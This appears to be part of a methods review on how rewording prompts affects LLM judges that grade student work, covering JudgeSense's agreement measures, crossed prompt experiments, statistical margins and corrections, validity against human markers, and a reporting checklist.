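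Each judge received every item four times, twice with one wording of the instructions and twice with another. For example, a judge might have to decide whether a statement is "factually correct" under one wording and whether it is "accurate" under the other. Repeat agreement is the share of items that get the same verdict when the prompt is identical. Rewording agreement is the share that get the same verdict under both wordings. Sensitivity is rewording agreement minus repeat agreement, so a negative number means that rewording the prompt changes verdicts more often than repeating it does.

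Here are two of the judges on the coherence task:

| Judge | Rewording agreement | Repeat agreement | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.616 | 0.670 | −0.054 |

Rewording the prompt changed DeepSeek's rating of 38% of the summaries and Claude's rating of only 21%. DeepSeek looks almost four times as steady as Claude in the last column only because it also changed its rating of 33% of the summaries when the prompt stayed the same. Both models ran at temperature zero, the least random setting, so even that doesn't guarantee repeatable ratings.

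Some algebra shows how noise hides sensitivity. For one answer, let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives mark $k$ with one wording, and $q_k$ the probability with the other. Two replies to the same prompt match with probability $\sum p_k^2$ or $\sum q_k^2$, depending on the wording, and replies to different wordings match with probability $\sum p_k q_k$. Sensitivity is therefore

$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\right) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

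A grader that always gives an answer a 3 with one wording and a 4 with the other has a sensitivity of −1. A noisier grader might give a 4 on 30% of attempts with the first wording and 70% with the second, and a 3 the rest of the time. Its average mark rises by 0.4, but its sensitivity is only −0.16 because the formula squares each change in probability. A grading study should therefore also report the difference between each answer's average marks under the two wordings, taken over repeated attempts.

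*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used more repetition to separate the effect of the prompt from chance variation. Two judges compared pairs of responses to ten questions, 20 times with each of two equivalent prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that changing the prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but a majority of 20 replies is much less likely to change by chance than a single reply.

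### How much rewording changes the verdicts

Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret a judge's sensitivity on a task if its repeat agreement is below 0.90. They chose this limit after a pilot in which a wrong setting had lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hidden the whole effect of rewording. The limit excludes 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task, including DeepSeek V4 Flash on coherence. The table shows the average sensitivity of the remaining judges and whether the effect is reliably larger than 0.02, or one verdict in 50.

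| Task | Judges | Average sensitivity | Reliably larger than 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 | yes |
| Factual accuracy, yes or no | 24 | −0.057 | yes |
| Better response, A or B | 20 | −0.045 | not established |
| More relevant passage, A or B | 24 | −0.034 | not established |

The limit of 0.90 affects these averages because repeat agreement is part of the sensitivity formula. Without the limit, the average for coherence shrinks to −0.158 and the average for relevance grows to −0.039, but the conclusions stay the same.

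The last column also depends on how many independent judges there are. Seven of the 25 judges come from Alibaba, and models from the same company share training data and methods, so they probably share weaknesses. If every judge counts as independent, all four effects are reliably larger than 0.02. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges by the company that trained them, the standard errors grew by 37% to 63%, and only two effects were still reliably larger than 0.02. A grading study that uses three Claude models likewise tests only one company's approach.

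The large effect on coherence comes partly from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its rating than a choice between two labels. When the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the effect shrank from −0.181 to −0.074. Most of the changes on the full scale were by a single point. Most school marks also use a scale, so the five-point figure is the better guide to grading. Using two labels can also hide a change, because the probability of a "yes" can drop a lot without the judge switching to "no".

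The software used to run a model can also affect how consistently it grades. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Claude Haiku through an agent harness, a program that sent it the items in batches of 50. On coherence, its repeat agreement fell from 0.998 to 0.684 and its rewording agreement from 0.792 to 0.560. A school should therefore test a model inside the marking software it plans to use.

### Lessons from a flawed test set

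The current JudgeSense replaces a version that Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew after reviewers criticised it. The earlier version had only 75 items, which were hard-coded in the program although the paper described them as coming from established benchmarks. When judges chose between two candidates, the correct one always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. One prompt wording also reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so a judge that answered both wordings correctly appeared to contradict itself. The researchers recognised that this was a fault in the test because it raised disagreement by nearly the same amount for every judge.

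The replacement also had problems before its release. In one build, the pair of wordings used for a statement revealed whether the statement was true, because the program alternated the wordings in step with the correct answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend finding the score of a rule that requires no understanding before reporting the models' scores.

A model's grades for student work can be compared with those from simple rules, such as giving everyone the most common mark or marking by length. If the length rule agrees with human markers as well as the model does, the model's agreement isn't evidence that it understood the answers. On the coherence task in JudgeSense, the best judge matched the human rating 45.2% of the time, only a little better than the 34.8% achieved by rating every summary a 4.

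Translating a grading prompt could also accidentally reverse the scale. German schools use 1 for the best grade, so a German prompt that asks for a mark from 1 to 5 needs to state which number is best.

### Whether the scoring method creates the sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity that researchers report comes from rigid methods of scoring the replies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of each prompt. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, they first scored Gemma 2 by comparing the probabilities it gave to the options. Its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When an LLM judge instead read Gemma's replies and decided whether they were correct, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives the range with the judge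 as 0.17, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. It was probably 0.017.)

A well-designed program can work as well as an LLM judge. On mathematics problems, accuracy was about as stable with a program that recognised different ways of writing the same expression as it was with the judge. A researcher would make the equivalent mistake in grading by rewording the output request, extracting the marks with a pattern that no longer fits the replies, and concluding that the model had assigned different grades.

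Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this evidence is about ways of scoring a model, whereas JudgeSense tests the LLM judge that does the scoring. If using a judge makes a benchmark less sensitive to wording, somebody still has to check how sensitive the judge itself is to wording. They add that their judges choose from a few fixed labels, so lenient matching can't inflate the results.

Misread replies can't explain the effect of −0.181 for coherence, because almost none of the judges' replies on that task were malformed. They are harder to rule out for relevance, because JudgeSense counts a malformed reply as a disagreement. On that task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave malformed replies to 32.7% of requests on one side of the paired wordings and 12.2% on the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that Claude's sensitivity of −0.158 for relevance is not evidence about wording, and they leave that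 figure out when they compare judges.

The human check by Hua and colleagues also does not rule out real sensitivity to wording. For 73% of the questions, people judged the model either right with all 12 wordings or wrong with all 12. For the other 27%, at least one wording changed whether the answer was correct, even though average accuracy hardly moved. A stable average is enough for comparing models, but if a change in wording lowers one student's mark, raising another's does not make up for it.

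### Crossing the parts of the prompt

To separate the effects of language, rubric and output format, an experiment has to vary each of them while everything else stays the same. Five choices cover most of the subject:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Instruction language | English, or the students' language |
| Rubric language | English, or the students' language |
| Rubric | left out, or included |
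| Standard answer | left out, or included |
| Output | score only, or a short explanation and then a score |

The question, the standard answer and the students' answers stay in the students' language throughout. Crossing the five choices, each with two options, means marking the same answers with all $2^5 = 32$ combinations. A prompt without a rubric has no rubric language, so eight of these combinations duplicate others and only 24 prompts are different. The duplicates can serve as repeat runs.

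Each cell of the experiment needs several wordings of the prompt, because Mehrabi and colleagues found that rewording English instructions could matter as much as translating them. A researcher could write three English versions, have each translated, and ask a second bilingual reader to check the translations. An effect of language is convincing only if it is clearly larger than the differences between wordings in the same language.

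Teachers should also confirm that the different wordings of a prompt ask for the same judgement. No independent reviewer checked this for the current version of JudgeSense. Teachers should have the model grade every answer with every wording. JudgeSense used only two of its five wordings for each item, so it can't show whether one wording gives more consistent results than another.

The experiment runs 24 prompts, each in three wordings, twice on each of 250 answers with three models from different companies, which takes 108,000 calls. At the price Frohn paid for GPT-5.4, that would cost about $350. Having two people mark the 250 answers could easily cost more.

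A smaller design is reasonable if it keeps the combinations that matter for the decision. A school that will always include a rubric and a standard answer can keep both fixed and test every combination of the other three choices, which takes eight prompts. The school will learn how language and output format together affect grades, but not whether the rubric helps.

Another option is to run a balanced half of the 32 cells. This relies on effects that depend on three or more choices at once being small. That is doubtful here, because instruction language and rubric language can only act together when there is a rubric, so their joint effect depends on three choices.

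### Main effects and interactions

The main effect of a choice is the average difference it makes across all the options for the other choices. There is an interaction when the effect of one choice depends on another. This invented table shows QWK for four prompts:

| | English rubric | Arabic rubric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Arabic instructions | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
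| Average | 0.60 | 0.68 | |

Instruction language has no main effect, because both rows average 0.64. The Arabic rubric has a main effect of 0.08, but it adds 0.12 with English instructions and only 0.04 with Arabic ones, which is an interaction. Arabic instructions do better than English ones with the English rubric but worse with the Arabic rubric, so a test that used only one rubric would be misleading about which instruction language is better. The main comparison in the Arabic essay experiment covered only the top row.

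Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (2026), ran a crossed experiment on real student work. They used 153 psychology essays from three UK universities and varied three parts of the prompt:

- The criteria were absent, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- The calibration was absent, information about how marks are usually distributed, or that information plus a warning that LLMs tend to give marks close to the average.
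- The scoring method was to give a mark directly, to assess three qualities of the essay first, or to choose a grade band first and then a mark within it.

Three models marked every essay with all 27 prompts. The table shows how much each part of the prompt contributed to the variation in error between prompts, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Part of the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
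|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | not significant | not significant | 57% (29–78) |
| Calibration | 24% (3–48) | not significant | not significant |
| Scoring method | 32% (6–56) | 35% (8–60) | not significant |

The criteria mattered most for Gemini but had no clear effect on the other two models. Corsi and colleagues conclude that no prompt recipe suits every model, which fits the large interaction between judge and prompting strategy that Mehrabi and colleagues found. But the intervals are very wide, and with only 27 prompts per model, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. Corsi and colleagues also found no significant interactions between the parts of the prompt, but their experiment had little power to detect any.

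Corsi and colleagues also compared the best and worst combinations of model and prompt at each university. Their root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight, differed by 3.8 to 5.1 marks out of 100. Each of the worst combinations did worse than giving every essay the average mark. They take this to mean that a badly chosen prompt can remove the useful information from a model's marks.

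The results don't support such a strong conclusion. At all three universities, the best and worst combinations used different models, so the gap isn't due to the prompt alone. A large error can also come from taking the same number of marks off every essay, which leaves their order unchanged.

### Choosing a prompt and reporting its results

The best-scoring of many prompts usually looks more accurate than it is. If 24 prompts would each match the human mark 65% of the time in the long run, and a researcher tested each one on a different set of 50 answers, the best would match on about 78% through luck alone. Testing every prompt on the same answers reduces this exaggeration, because some of the luck then affects all the prompts alike, but doesn't remove it.

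Researchers should choose the prompt using one set of answers, the selection set, and report its performance on another, the reporting set, that played no part in the choice. All of a student's answers should be in the same set. If teachers will use the prompt for new questions, the reporting set should include questions that are not in the selection set. Any graded examples in the prompt should come from the selection set.

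Corsi and colleagues chose their best prompts on the same 153 essays they used to measure the gaps, so they describe those gaps as upper bounds. They have set aside another 611 essays to test whether the chosen prompts also work on new ones.

### How many answers to use

If a model gives exactly the human mark to a share $a$ of $n$ answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

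For an agreement rate of 0.65, this gives:

| Answers | Margin |
|---|---|
| 17 | ±0.23 |
| 50 | ±0.13 |
| 250 | ±0.06 |
| 1,000 | ±0.03 |

The Arabic experiment had about 17 answers for one of its questions. With 17 answers, an observed rate of 0.65 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.42 to 0.88. Halving that range takes four times as many answers.

Comparing two prompts is more precise if both mark the same answers. Suppose one prompt matches the human mark on 163 of 250 answers and another matches on 175. Both match on 143 answers, only the first matches on 20, and only the second matches on 32. The difference between the prompts depends only on the 52 answers where just one of them matches. The second prompt leads by 4.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of 5.6 points. With two separate groups of 250 answers, the margin would be 8.2 points. The lead is smaller than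 either margin, so the second prompt may be no better.

QWK has no such simple formula for its margin, but a paired bootstrap works for any measure:

1. Draw 250 answers at random from the 250, allowing repeats, and keep each answer's human mark together with the marks from both prompts.
2. Calculate QWK for each prompt on this sample, and record the difference.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

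If each student answered several questions, the program should draw students rather than answers, because one student's answers tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. JudgeSense has the same problem, since its 250 summaries describe only 92 documents. Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated their analysis by drawing documents, and the result hardly changed, but that won't be true of every dataset.

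Intervals can be wide even in a fairly large study. Tiwari used 300 responses, but the interval for the correlation with human scores runs from 0.145 to 0.405 for one judge and from 0.178 to 0.491 for the other. The two intervals overlap too much to show which judge is better.

Testing more prompts makes a false positive more likely. With 24 prompts, one of them the baseline, there are 23 comparisons against the baseline. If none of the other prompts really differs from it, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 69%.

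Holm's correction accounts for multiple comparisons by ordering the p-values from smallest to largest. With 23 comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/23, the next below 0.05/22, and so on until one fails. This is strict, so it suits a few comparisons planned in advance, such as English against Arabic instructions. For exploratory comparisons, the Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false findings but limits their expected share of all findings. JudgeSense uses Holm's correction for its four tasks and Benjamini–Hochberg for individual judges.

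A researcher should also decide in advance what difference is too small to matter. Almost any change in wording will shift a model's probabilities slightly, so a large enough study will nearly always find a statistically significant difference. Bellibatlu and colleagues admit that they set their threshold of 0.02 after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

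A small effect in a small study does not prove that grades are stable when the prompt changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues interpret 87 combinations of judge and task, and in 36 of them they had too little data to detect an effect as small as the one they measured.

### Testing validity separately

These stability checks don't show whether the marks are right. Llama 3 8B was the more consistent of Tiwari's two judges, but on a scale from 0 to 100 it scored responses 23.0 points too high on average, compared with 9.5 for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's correlation with human scores was 0.592 on factual questions but only 0.026 on mathematics, so a single overall figure would hide how poorly its mathematics scores matched human ones. The two judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.531, more closely than either judge's did with human scores, so agreement between two models is a poor substitute for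 human marking.

At least two trained people should mark the reporting set independently, without seeing each other's marks or the model's. The study should report how well they agree with each other, and compare the model's marks with theirs using mean shift and rank correlation as well as QWK.

The effect of a shift in marks depends on where the grade boundaries are. Corsi and colleagues drew their essays from a larger collection with an average mark of 63.5 and a standard deviation of 10.1. If the marks in that collection follow a bell curve, a prompt that lowers every mark by 3 moves about 12% of students below 60, the usual boundary for an upper second-class mark in the UK, but only about 1% below 40, the usual pass mark. A study should therefore count how many students change grade or go from pass to fail when the prompt changes.

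Results for the whole class can also hide a change that affects one group. Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems* (2025), took 394 mathematics answers by US school students that contained features of African American Vernacular English. They made a second version of each answer that replaced one of those features, for instance by changing "you is" to "you are". GPT-4o marked both versions from 0 to 4.

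Siedahmed and colleagues found no clear penalty for dialect. The original answers scored 0.02 lower on average than the edited versions, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.09. They describe their test as paired, but the interval is about as wide as an unpaired test would give. The two versions of each answer were almost identical, so a paired test should have been far more precise and might have detected a small penalty. Many of the edited answers also kept other features of the dialect.

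A second prompt, which told GPT-4o not to mark students down for the dialect, raised the marks of the original answers by 0.34 and those of the edited answers by 0.26, so most of the gain did not depend on the feature the researchers had replaced. The new prompt also dropped "complete explanation or justification" from the description of the top mark, which may account for much of the rise. The comparison included no human marks, so it can't show which prompt was more accurate. A school should compare the model's mean shift across groups of students. Editing answers in pairs is a good way to test whether the language itself causes a difference.

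Each language needs its own check against human markers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* reviewed 33 papers, of which 23 compared the LLM judge with human ratings or other trusted labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. One team built a judge of dialogue for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Of the eight papers with no such comparison, three used LLM judges on languages with little training data, where mistakes are more likely.

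### What to report

The same review includes a checklist for studies that use LLM judges. A study of prompts for grading should report:

- the full text of every prompt, with the language of each part and who checked the translations
- the exact model version, the date, the settings and the software that sent the requests
- how many answers, students and questions there were, and which of them the researchers used to choose the prompt
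- repeat agreement and rewording agreement, as well as the difference between them
- how many replies were unusable, for each prompt
- how well the human markers agreed with each other, and their experience with the subject and the language
- QWK, rank correlation and mean shift against the human marks, with intervals
- how many students would change grade, or go from pass to fail, under a different prompt
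- the results for each language and each group of students
- every prompt that the researchers tried, and which comparisons they planned in advance
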